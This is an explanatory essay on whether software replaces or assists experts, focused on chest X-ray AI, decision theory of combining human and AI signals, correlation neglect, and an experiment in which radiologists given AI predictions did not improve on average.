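# Complement or Substitute: Why Expert Work Is Rarely Fully Automated, and Where Decision Aids Fit

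## What it means for software to replace or assist an expert

Expert work is work that society entrusts to people with long training and, usually, a licence, such as diagnosing a disease, advising on a contract, or deciding whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. Software now does parts of this work as well as professionals do, or better. The standard example is radiology, the medical specialty that interprets X-rays and other scans. Yet in most hospitals a radiologist still reads each image and signs the report. Economists, doctors and lawyers give different reasons for this and disagree about how long it will last. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because "replace", "assist" and "complement" each have several meanings.

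### Prediction, judgement and authority

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) divides a decision, such as whether to send a patient for a biopsy, into prediction and judgement. Prediction means using known information to generate new information, which need not be about the future. For example, turning the pixels of a scan into a probability that a mass is malignant is a prediction. Judgement means working out the value of each possible action in each possible state of the world. In the biopsy decision, this includes working out how bad it would be to biopsy a harmless mass and how bad it would be to leave a malignant one alone.

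The decision maker picks the action x with the highest expected payoff, which is the sum over all states θ of u(x, θ) × P(θ | s), where s is the signal from the scan. Prediction supplies the probabilities P, and judgement supplies the payoffs u. Textbook decision theory takes u as given, whereas the three economists assume that a person has to discover it, which takes time and effort. Their example is a bank deciding whether to accept a card payment. If the bank knew the payment was fraudulent, it would simply refuse it. If it has only a probability of fraud, it also needs to know how bad it is to insult an honest customer compared with letting a fraud through.

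*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as a threshold for a radiologist. The radiologist calls a case positive when p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of disease, exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is odds of 1 to 20, or a probability just under 5%. If a miss is only five times as bad, the threshold is about 17%. Two doctors who both put the chance of disease at 10% can therefore act differently because they weigh the errors differently, without either having misread the scan.

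Judgement can be exercised once for all patients instead of separately for each one. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a companion paper on jobs, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) note that automating a whole decision requires someone to specify in advance what to do for every prediction the software might produce. A hospital that lets software act on everything above 5% exercises judgement when it sets that threshold. But it loses the ability to adjust the decision to each patient, including for things that are hard to code, such as a doctor's sense of what the patient would want.

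Who has authority, the right to make the final decision, is a separate question. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who chooses whether to give that authority to a worker or an AI system. The employer does not always choose the better predictor, because a worker who expects the software to decide most cases puts less effort into learning about any of them. An employer who needs that effort may prefer to leave the worker in charge.

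A person can also hold authority on paper without exercising it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI support for managers, uses the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal authority and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. Software that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while a manager keeps the formal sign-off. A radiologist who approves machine-written reports at high speed could easily be in the same position.

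### From the unaided expert to full automation

A lifelong smoker has a cough and recent weight loss, but their chest X-ray looks normal. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) uses such a patient to show that the history may still call for a CT scan, which shows far more detail, even when the X-ray is normal. The decision at issue is what to write in the report, which the patient's own doctor then acts on.

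| Arrangement | Who predicts | Who weighs the errors | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided expert | Radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| Decision aid | Software and radiologist | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| Case sorting | Software on every image, radiologist on those it passes on | Whoever set the software's cut-off, then the radiologist | Software on some images, radiologist on the rest |
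| Full automation | Software | Whoever set the software's rule | Software |

A radiologist working without software might report clear lungs on a chest X-ray but still suggest a CT scan because the request form says "smoker" and "weight loss". A decision aid leaves that routine in place and adds a prediction. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes a typical aid, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale. It detects and locates lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities. It would presumably mark nothing on the smoker's X-ray, but the radiologist could still suggest a CT scan based on the request form.

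Some aids go further and draft text for the expert. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), Aidoc has built software that analyses a chest X-ray and writes preliminary text for the report. The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not authorise the software's sale. The radiologist still has the final say, but starts from the software's draft instead of a blank page.

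With case sorting, some images never reach a radiologist. ChestLink, made by Oxipit, reports and signs off the X-rays it finds normal, and no radiologist reads them. The others go to the radiologist's worklist with the software's findings marked, so for those patients it serves as a decision aid. Sectra's sales page, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, presents the product as a way to answer the question "does this chest X-ray need a radiologist?" The smoker's image would probably leave the department with a normal report and no suggestion of a CT scan, unless the hospital had a way to send it to a radiologist afterwards. Nash and colleagues propose letting the treating doctor ask for a radiologist's reading. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed eleven studies and found that software could handle a weighted average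 of 42.3% of chest X-rays alone, with a range from 15.0% to 99.8%.

Cases can be sorted into more than two groups. Agarwal and colleagues consider a system that uses the software's prediction for each case to decide whether a radiologist reads it without the prediction, reads it with the prediction, or does not read it.

Under full automation, software would report every image, including abnormal ones, and no person would check a report before it took effect. For the individual smoker, this is the same as having an image sorted out as normal, since no radiologist sees it in either case. Case sorting and full automation differ only when we look at all of a department's patients, so the claim that "a radiologist remains in charge" is incomplete unless it specifies which images the radiologist sees.

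All the mixed arrangements are partial automation, and so is dividing work by step instead of by patient. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps that a firm can leave to people, give to people with AI help, or automate in consecutive groups. Radiology departments automated one step years ago when they adopted speech recognition to type dictated reports, which eliminated transcription jobs but not radiologists' jobs.

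### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements when having one raises what the other adds, and substitutes when having one lowers it. Write V for the value of the result. A radiologist and a piece of software are complements if

V(both) − V(software alone) > V(radiologist alone) − V(neither),

and substitutes if the inequality runs the other way. Since buyers pay for what an input adds, improving or cheapening one input tends to raise demand for its complements and lower demand for its substitutes.

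Researchers who study how people work with AI use "complementarity" in a different sense. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines it as the case in which a person with software makes smaller errors than either would alone. "Team gain" is a less confusing name, because a person and software can achieve this and still be substitutes. Suppose that, out of 100 X-rays, calling everything normal gets 50 right, a radiologist gets 80, the software gets 90 and the two together get 95. This is a team gain, but the radiologist adds 30 correct answers without the software and only 5 with it. The two are therefore substitutes, and a hospital might well ask whether 5 more correct answers justify the radiologist's salary.

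The result of the inequality also depends on what one puts into it. Economists who study wages put in labour and capital. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) treat workers and machines as perfect substitutes within any single task, since either can do it, but as imperfect substitutes in the economy as a whole, because each specialises in the tasks it does relatively well. They warn against assuming that technology that "augments" workers raises their pay. If a tool lets radiologists read twice as many scans an hour but hospitals order no more scans, hospitals need fewer radiologist hours.

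Within one job, the inputs are tasks. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists 29 for a radiologist, including taking histories, advising other doctors, performing biopsies and supervising staff. Agrawal and colleagues counted two that image-recognition software directly affects. The effect on the other 27 depends on how the tasks combine. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each task, so one bad step spoils the result. In such a job, software that does one task well makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Suppose the quality of a radiologist's work is the quality of the reading times the quality of the advice to the treating doctor. Improving the advice by 0.1 then adds 0.05 if the reading scores 0.5, but 0.09 if software has raised the reading to 0.9.

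The inputs can also be pieces of information about one patient. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, call two signals complements if each becomes more valuable once the other is available, and substitutes if each becomes less valuable. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, describe substitutes in terms of diminishing marginal value, meaning that each new piece of information is worth less than the last. Two readings of the same X-ray are usually substitutes, since the second mostly repeats the first. An X-ray from today and one from two years ago can be complements, because it takes both to see whether a small shadow has grown. The definition used by Börgers and colleagues is strict because it requires the relation to hold in every decision problem, and many pairs of signals are complements for one decision and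 substitutes for another.

Software that replaces experts at one task may reduce or increase the demand for their job. Suppose a department handles 1,000 scans a week, and each takes ten minutes of a radiologist's time: six to read the images and four to choose the right scan, talk to the treating doctor and recommend a next step. If software takes over all the reading, the same 1,000 scans need 4,000 minutes of radiologist time instead of 10,000. But results now arrive sooner and cost less, so doctors order more scans. At 2,500 scans a week, the department needs as much radiologist time as it did before the software, and at 3,000 it needs a fifth more.

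Those figures are made up, and volume would have to rise a lot to produce that result. Agrawal and colleagues make the argument without numbers and call the net effect an empirical question. They also doubt that a radiologist has to do the remaining four minutes of work. A family doctor might be better placed to choose the treatment, and an experienced technologist might be better placed to supervise the scanning.

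### Out of reach, uneconomic or forbidden

When a person still makes a decision that software might make, there are at least three possible explanations, which people often confuse. The first is that full automation may be technically out of reach. The smoker's history matters, and software that receives only the image cannot take it into account, however well it reads the image. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difficulty of getting such histories for training partly to logistics and partly to privacy law, so even this obstacle is not purely technical.

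Automation may also be possible but not worth the money. Self-driving trucks spread early in the iron mines of the Pilbara, in Western Australia. The sites are easier to automate than public roads, but Agrawal and colleagues also point to the cost of labour, because the heat and the distance of more than 1,000 miles to the nearest major city make drivers unusually expensive. The same truck might not pay for itself where drivers are cheap. Similarly, software that reads a rare kind of scan might not be worth the money for a hospital that takes only thirty a year, because somebody has to build, test and monitor it whatever the volume.

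The law may also forbid software from replacing the expert. ChestLink carries a CE mark, the sign that a product complies with European Union law, and Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes the certificate as opening the way to 32 European markets. But Nash and colleagues explain that the United Kingdom's regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to be the final signatory of a report, so a hospital there cannot legally let the product sign off any image alone. Similarly, bail law in the United States asks judges to base their decisions on a prediction of whether the defendant will flee or commit another crime. Statistical software can make that prediction, but a judge still makes the decision.

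The distinction matters because each obstacle has a different remedy, whether better software or data, lower costs or higher volume, or a change in the law. It also prevents a mistaken inference: the fact that a British hospital has a radiologist is not evidence that the software is inaccurate, since the hospital would need one either way. A legal obstacle can also leave the technical question unanswered. Vasilev and colleagues blame regulatory barriers for the scarcity of thorough trials under real conditions, but legislators would want to see such trials before removing the barriers.

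### The common argument for the decision aid

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues report a widespread reply that radiologists will use the software, and that this is better than replacing them. People make similar arguments about lawyers and judges. When its usual parts are put together, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

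1. Experts hold information about the case that the software lacks.
2. The last stretch of automation, the step from handling most cases to handling all of them, costs more than it saves.
3. The tasks that software leaves over need the expert.
4. The law requires a responsible person.
5. Therefore the best available arrangement is an expert with a decision aid.

Each premise can fail even if the others hold. The first fails if hospitals feed the patient's history to the software along with the image. The second fails if the cost of handling unusual cases drops, or if one system serves so many hospitals that the cost hardly matters. The third fails if a nurse or a technologist can do the leftover tasks. The fourth fails if a legislature amends the rule, and it weakens if the rule requires a signature but nobody checks what the signatory read.

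The premises also don't establish the conclusion. The second and third support case sorting about as well as they support a decision aid. All four together are reasons to keep an expert, but not to show the expert the software's prediction. Showing the prediction assumes that experts will combine it sensibly with what they already know, which Agarwal and colleagues tested with 227 radiologists.

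## When machine advice adds to what the expert knows

A decision aid can help an expert only as much as its advice adds to what the expert already knows, however carefully the expert uses it. A mediocre program can add a surprising amount, and an excellent one can add almost nothing. Economists have explained why this happens and how an expert who uses the advice carelessly can end up worse off than without it.

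### The value of a signal

In decision theory, the value of information is how much it could improve a decision. The analyst assigns a loss to each kind of mistake. The value of a signal S, written v(S), is the expected loss from the best decision without any signal, minus the expected loss from the best decision with S. This value is never negative, because a decision maker can always ignore the signal.

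Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, apply this measure to an expert with information H who receives advice A from software. The advice is worth v(A) to someone who knows nothing else. To the expert it is worth

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H),

the value of having both minus the value of what the expert had already. Tests of software on its own measure v(A), so a hospital that buys the program with the best test scores may not be buying the best aid for its doctors.

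In their example, a disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a program each flag 70% of sick people and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their mistakes are independent. In a million people, each flags 700 of the 1,000 who are sick but also 9,990 who are healthy, so a flag from only one of them means, before considering the other's result, a 6.5% chance of disease. They both flag the same 490 sick people but only about 100 of the same healthy people, so two flags together mean an 83.1% chance.

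The value of this jump depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a sick person is as bad as treating a healthy one, treatment makes sense only above 50%. With one opinion, nobody reaches that level, so the doctor treats nobody and misses all 1,000 sick people, just as with no opinion. Each source alone is therefore worth nothing. With both, the doctor treats the people with two flags, misses 510 sick people and treats about 100 healthy ones. The loss falls from 1,000 to 610, and the doctor and the program are complements because the whole gain of 390 comes from having them together.

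Now suppose the doctor and the program stay the same, but a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless treatment, as it might be for a deadly disease with a cheap and harmless cure. Treatment makes sense when the chance of disease is above 1%, so a single flag is enough. One source alone cuts the loss from 99,000 to about 39,700, and adding the other brings it down to about 28,800. The two are substitutes because the second source reduces the loss by 10,900 when the first is there and by 59,300 when it is not.

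Börgers and colleagues call two signals complements or substitutes only if the same answer holds for every decision, so they would call this pair neither. They show that their question is equivalent to ranking two auxiliary signals by the statistician David Blackwell's criterion, under which one signal ranks above another only if it is at least as useful whatever the payoffs. A hospital needs to know only whether the aid adds value for the decisions it makes, but to find out it has to specify how bad each error is.

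Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of v(A | H) to v(A) can take any value from zero upwards. Their proof for large ratios uses software whose answer is scrambled by noise that the expert can see. In a medical version, half the X-rays in an archive are mirror images, and a program must identify which lung contains a mass. Its answer is no better than a coin toss. A technician who knows which films are mirrored, but has not looked at this one, also has no idea where the mass is. Together they can locate it every time. So a fact that doesn't help predict the disease by itself may still be very useful if it shows when to trust the software.

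At the other extreme, a program that repeats the radiologist's reading of an X-ray gives the radiologist no new information, though it might help a nurse a great deal. Making it more accurate may not help the radiologist much if it only gets better at detecting what the radiologist already sees.

v(A | H) is hard to measure because H is in the expert's head. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, use the expert's recorded decisions instead. They train one statistical model to predict the outcome from those decisions and another to predict it from the decisions plus the software's output. They then compare the payoffs from acting on each model's predictions. The difference estimates the most that anyone could gain by adding the software to the expert's decisions. This is not quite v(A | H), because it also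 includes the value of facts that the expert had but failed to use. In their experiment with people recruited online, the AI model that scored higher on this measure also improved people's decisions more.

### Counting the same facts twice

The 83.1% figure holds only if the doctor and the program make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the same harmless shadows mislead both, so that the program also flags half of the healthy people the doctor flags, while the two still catch sick people independently. The people flagged by both then include 490 who are sick and about 5,000 who are healthy, so their chance of disease is 9%. A doctor who assumes independence will still put the chance at 83% and will treat about ten healthy people for every sick one. Treating two opinions as independent evidence when they rest partly on the same facts is called correlation neglect.

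Amin and colleagues model an expert who gets advice from software while estimating an unknown number Y, such as the size of a tumour. The loss is the squared error of the estimate. There is a large pool of small, independent clues about Y. The expert has some of them and the software has some, and each reports the average of its own. The information overlap λ is the share of the software's clues that the expert already has. If the software uses 50 clues about a patient and the doctor already has 30 of them, λ is 0.6.

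The model describes each source by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. Write τ_0 for the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, τ_H for the expert's information and τ_A for the software's. An expert with correlation neglect knows how reliable each source is, but combines them as if they shared nothing:

estimate = (τ_0 μ_0 + τ_H H + τ_A A) / T, where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

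and μ_0 is the best guess before seeing any clues.

The error of this estimate is a weighted sum of three errors. Each has variance 1/τ and weight τ/T, so each contributes τ/T² to the variance, and together they contribute T/T², or 1/T. If the sources really were independent, that would be the whole loss. But the errors of H and A have a covariance of λ/τ_H, because of the shared clues. The covariance adds twice the product of the two weights times λ/τ_H, which simplifies to 2λτ_A/T². The expert's expected loss is therefore

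1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

The expert believes the loss is only 1/T, so the expert is overconfident as well as wrong more often than necessary. The extra term arises because shared clues make the advice less informative and because the expert gives those clues double weight.

The expert alone has a loss of 1/(τ_0 + τ_H), and the software alone has a loss of 1/(τ_0 + τ_A). Comparing these with the advised expert's loss gives two thresholds. Advice helps the expert once τ_A exceeds

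(τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

When λ is below one half this is negative, so even very weak advice helps. When λ is above one half, weak advice does harm. The software alone beats the advised expert once τ_A exceeds

[τ_H − 2λτ_0 + √((τ_H − 2λτ_0)² + 8λτ_H(τ_0 + τ_H))] / 4λ.

With τ_0 = τ_H = 1 and λ = 0.6, advice starts to help at a software precision of 0.40, and the software alone does better from about 1.21. The table gives the losses at three levels of precision. Its last column is for an ideal expert who correctly allows for the overlap.

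| Software's precision τ_A | Expert alone | Software alone | Expert with advice, correlation neglect | Expert with advice, ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

At a precision of 0.2, the software contains some new information, and ideal use would cut the loss by 0.008. But correlation neglect adds 0.013 to the loss, so the expert does slightly worse than without the advice. At 1.0, the software is exactly as good as the expert, and its advice brings the expert's loss down to 0.467. This is a team gain, because the loss is lower than either achieves alone. At 1.5, the advice helps the expert even more, but the hospital would get a lower loss by using the software alone. Correlation neglect now adds 0.036 to the loss, because the expert gives more weight to a more precise source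 and so counts the shared clues more heavily.

The range in which the advised expert is best shrinks as overlap rises, and in this example it disappears at λ = 0.75. Above that, the best policy in the model is to use the expert alone until the software is better, and then to use the software alone.

Radiology is plausibly a high-overlap field, since the software and the radiologist look at the same picture, but this is unproven. A program may detect patterns that no radiologist notices, and those would count as new clues. Amin and colleagues do not estimate λ for any real task and leave that to future work.

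### Whether software alone wins in the end

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if software keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. The second condition matters because an expert who correctly combined the software's advice with their own knowledge would never do worse than the software. At the very least, they could copy its answer. In the model, full automation does better only because experts make mistakes when combining the two.

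That is a weaker reason to keep the expert than it seems. At a software precision of 1.5, the ideal expert's loss is 0.397 and the software's is 0.400. The model leaves out the expert's time, and almost any value placed on it would exceed a gain of 0.003. Suppose the expert's time adds 0.04 to the loss on each case. Then even at a precision of 1.0, where the software is no better than the expert, the total loss is 0.540 for the expert alone, 0.507 for the expert with advice and correlation neglect, and 0.500 for the software. Counting the expert's time therefore makes automation preferable before the software outperforms the expert. An expert who used the advice ideally would have a total loss of 0.484 at that precision and would still be worth employing, so training would be worthwhile for a while.

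Whether people learn is an empirical question, and they could also get worse. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse team gains without assuming anything about clues or precision. If the expert goes along with the software whenever the two agree, the team beats the software only when the expert fixes more errors than they introduce by overturning correct answers. When the software is right in 95 cases out of 100, the expert has only five errors to fix but could wrongly overturn any of the other 95 answers. In seven clinical case studies, they also found what they call a "dominance trap", in which a large advantage for the software can discourage people from correcting it. Better software would then make its users less useful for a reason unrelated to overlap.

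Amin and colleagues suggest that designers address this by training software to predict what experts miss, which would lower λ. Another option is to separate what is new in the advice from what the expert already knows. In the example with a precision of 1.5, an expert who could see the software's clues and drop the repeats would reach a loss of 0.385, better than the software's 0.400. But Amin and colleagues also cite experiments in which adding explanations to AI advice did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it, so showing people more information does not guarantee that they will separate what is new from what they already know.

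The argument also depends on the software having access to enough of the facts. In the model, the software's precision stops rising once it has used every clue available to it. At an overlap of 0.6, a precision of 1.21 means that the software shares about 73% (0.6 × 1.21) of the expert's information. If more than 27% of what the expert knows never reaches a computer, the software cannot cross the threshold, however well it analyses the rest. The missing information might include a doctor's observation that a patient winced during the examination, or that her husband was answering for her.

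The boundary can move. Amin and colleagues treat λ as roughly constant for a field only while the software draws on the same kinds of sources. A hospital that starts recording consultations, or links its imaging software to patients' records, gives the software new information. The doctor already had much of this information, so the overlap may rise as the software gets stronger. Both changes favour leaving the doctor out. I would therefore put little weight on the word "unavoidable" without evidence about a particular field.

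### Testing whether doctors hold extra information

The claim that doctors hold information a program lacks is hard to check, because whatever the program lacks is usually missing from researchers' data as well. Comparing the accuracy of doctors and programs does not settle the question, because a doctor may notice something important that is not in the record and still be less accurate overall if the doctor uses the recorded facts less precisely.

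Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test of whether doctors use relevant information that isn't in the patient's record. The test pairs patients whose recorded facts are identical, then repeatedly reshuffles the doctors' decisions by swapping them at random within pairs. If the decisions reflect nothing relevant beyond the record, a swap is as likely to make them more accurate as less. If the real decisions are more accurate than nearly all the reshuffled ones, the doctors were using something outside the record. The result applies to every algorithm restricted to the same facts, however sophisticated, because none could distinguish between the patients in a pair.

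The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency rooms of three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates the risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, or died or was readmitted within 30 days.

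The formula would have been right more often than the doctors, but it would have missed slightly more of the patients who had one of these bad outcomes. Doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had a bad outcome, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, and admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have been right 66% of the time. The doctors admitted 99% of the patients with bad outcomes, while the two rules would have admitted 98% and 97%. For every 1,000 patients, the first rule would miss roughly four more people than the doctors and avoid about fifty needless admissions, so which is better depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless admission.

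The swap test gave a much clearer result. In 42 of 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts, the doctors admitted the patient who went on to have a bad outcome and sent home the one who did not. They did the reverse in two pairs, and in the other 956, swapping made no difference to the number of errors. If the doctors had been guessing, a split at least as good as 42 to 2 would occur less than once in ten billion tries. The doctors may have known, for example, whether a patient took blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous. The score leaves this out, and the patient's electronic record may too.

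This is good evidence that the doctors had extra information, but weak evidence of how much. Only 44 pairs in 1,000 could count for or against them. The comparison also used just nine facts, chosen for a score published in 2000, and a program that read the medication list and the nurses' notes might well close the gap. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that the test also does not account for decisions that affect the outcome. Admission makes an urgent procedure more likely, so some patients may count as correctly admitted partly because a doctor admitted them. At these hospitals a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

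### Software that asks its own questions

Newer software can ask about things a nine-input formula omits, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) presented a study, published in *Science*, of MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

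*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a paper on the system and its benchmark, turns 304 of the journal's cases into simulated step-by-step encounters. The doctor or the software starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has the case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. MAI-DxO runs on top of an ordinary language model and makes it play a panel of doctors who propose possible diagnoses and choose the next question or test. The benchmark also adds up the cost of the visits and tests.

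These results weaken the argument from the patient's history more than another success at reading scans would, because this software can ask patients about smoking and weight loss directly. In the overlap model, this means the software has access to more clues, including many that only the doctor used to have.

But the simulation gives both sides the same pool, so it cannot show what a doctor learns by being in the room. Nobody can notice that the patient is pale, or hesitates before answering a question about alcohol, unless the file mentions it. The file exists because doctors examined the patient and wrote down what seemed important. Finding the right questions was an achievement for the software, but it got clear answers because doctors had already done that work, whereas real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and sometimes lie.

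The choice of cases also matters, because journals publish cases that are unusual and that somebody eventually solved. A program that favours rare diagnoses could do well on these and badly in an ordinary clinic, where it would send healthy people for biopsies. The emergency cases partly answer this worry, since the software kept a large lead there. Comparing the software with generalists also helps it on the harder cases, because a hospital would normally refer those patients to specialists.

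EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study used estimated test costs and did not establish any effect on patients' health. The study also compared software alone with doctors alone, so its results can't be used to estimate v(A | H). The doctors, who scored 36%, might have solved some of the cases the software missed or none of them, and the argument for keeping a doctor involved depends heavily on which is true.

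According to Begeek's *DxO : l’IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026), Microsoft plans to try the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its recommendations with those of the doctors. Alur and colleagues' test would suit such a study. Researchers could pair patients for whom the system made the same prediction and check whether the doctors could tell which patient in each pair was in more danger.

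## What happened when radiologists were given AI predictions

Agarwal and colleagues reported an experiment with 227 professional radiologists in a paper they first circulated in July 2023 and revised in August 2026. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, and they moved towards its predictions when they saw them, but their diagnoses did not improve on average.

### The experiment

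The participants read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. Each case came in one of four forms: the image alone, with the patient's clinical history, with AI predictions, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The predictions came from CheXpert, a program that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each possible finding.

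For each finding, the radiologist used a slider to give the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area where the lung should be full of air) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormality in the heart or the space between the lungs).

Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so the researchers wanted to compare each one with themselves. But a radiologist who reads the same X-ray twice may remember it. The researchers therefore used three designs:

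- 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each form, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 patients in all four forms, in sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without predictions and then read the same patients again with them.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the experiment measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five chest specialists from Mount Sinai Hospital, each with at least ten years of experience. Each specialist read every case with the patient's history and estimated the probability of each finding. A finding counted as present if their average estimate was above 50%.

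### Better software, but no better radiologists

The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a random patient who has a finding gets a higher predicted probability of it than a random patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the maximum is 1. CheXpert scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own reports scored 0.88, so the reports contained information that CheXpert's predictions lacked.

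The researchers measured a radiologist's error as the distance between the reported probability and the panel's verdict, coded as 0 or 1. With the image alone, the error averaged 0.226. Adding the history cut it by 0.009, or 4%. Adding the AI predictions raised it by 0.003, which could easily be chance, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an average improvement of much more than 2%. The predictions did influence the radiologists, since the gap between their probabilities and CheXpert's shrank by about 18%. They also spent about 4% longer on each case.

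Average accuracy stayed flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Seeing CheXpert's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the predicted chance of a finding was below 20%, but less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the predictions than without.

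Even the gains are a weak argument for a decision aid, because when CheXpert was confident that a finding was absent, it was more accurate alone than the radiologists who saw its prediction. The losses must come from radiologists making some mistake in using the predictions, since they can always disregard them.

### Too little weight and double counting

The researchers describe how radiologists revise their views with an equation that they adapt from the economist David Grether. It uses odds, p / (1 − p), because evidence multiplies odds. If a prediction is six times as likely for patients who have a finding as for patients who do not, it should multiply the odds by six. On a log scale, multiplying becomes adding:

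log(odds after seeing the prediction) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before).

A person who reasons correctly has b = d = 1 and judges the strength of the AI's evidence in light of what they already know. If b is smaller than d, the person gives the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, which is called automation neglect. The opposite error, where b is larger than d, is called automation bias.

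In the version that best fits the data, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and sees a prediction that should multiply the odds by six. The correct odds are then 6 to 4, or 60%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at 32%, mainly because the prediction multiplies the odds by only 6 to the power of 0.26, or about 1.6.

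Automation neglect reduces the benefit of good advice, but it cannot by itself make the advice harmful. Suppose that d is 1 and that the radiologist recommends follow-up above 33%, which is the right threshold for someone who thinks a false alarm is half as bad as a miss, as the median participant's choices implied. A radiologist who underweights the prediction moves in the right direction, but not far enough. If they still cross the threshold, a perfect reasoner would have crossed it too. If they don't, they make the same decision they would have made without the software. The radiologist who starts at 20% would reach only 28% and would not recommend the follow-up that the evidence supports, but they would not have recommended it unaided either.

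Correlation neglect, the habit of counting shared evidence twice, can do harm. Suppose that 15% of patients have a finding. A radiologist notices a faint haze and estimates the chance at 30%, while CheXpert predicts 35%. To someone who hasn't seen the image, 35% is evidence for the finding, because it is well above 15%. But suppose CheXpert's prediction is based on the same haze, and that it is usually much higher when such a haze is disease. Then 35% is weak evidence against the finding, and the correct estimate is, say, 25%. A radiologist with correlation neglect treats the prediction as new evidence for the finding. Even if they give it a weight of 0.26, their estimate rises from 30% to 36%. They now recommend a follow-up that neither a perfect reasoner nor an unaided radiologist would have recommended.

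These numbers are invented, but the same pattern appears in the data. The researchers used the two designs in which the same person read the same X-ray with and without predictions. They trained a statistical model to estimate the correct probability from the unaided report and CheXpert's prediction, then compared this estimate with the probability the radiologist reported after seeing the prediction. When CheXpert gave a figure between 20% and 60%, correct reasoning would have lowered the radiologists' probabilities on average, but the radiologists raised them. Only the version of the equation with correlation neglect, among those the researchers compared, reproduces this pattern.

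In 22.5% of readings, the prediction's direction reversed once the model adjusted for what the radiologist already knew. Seeing the prediction raised the average error in those readings by 0.042. In another 25.1%, a radiologist with correlation neglect would move in the right direction without overshooting, and the error fell by 0.095. In the remaining half, such a radiologist would move in the right direction but might overshoot, and the error rose by 0.032.

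Radiologists revised their estimates downwards when CheXpert was confident that a finding was absent, which is also where they improved most clearly. This counts against the idea that they never revise downwards because a missed finding could get them sued.

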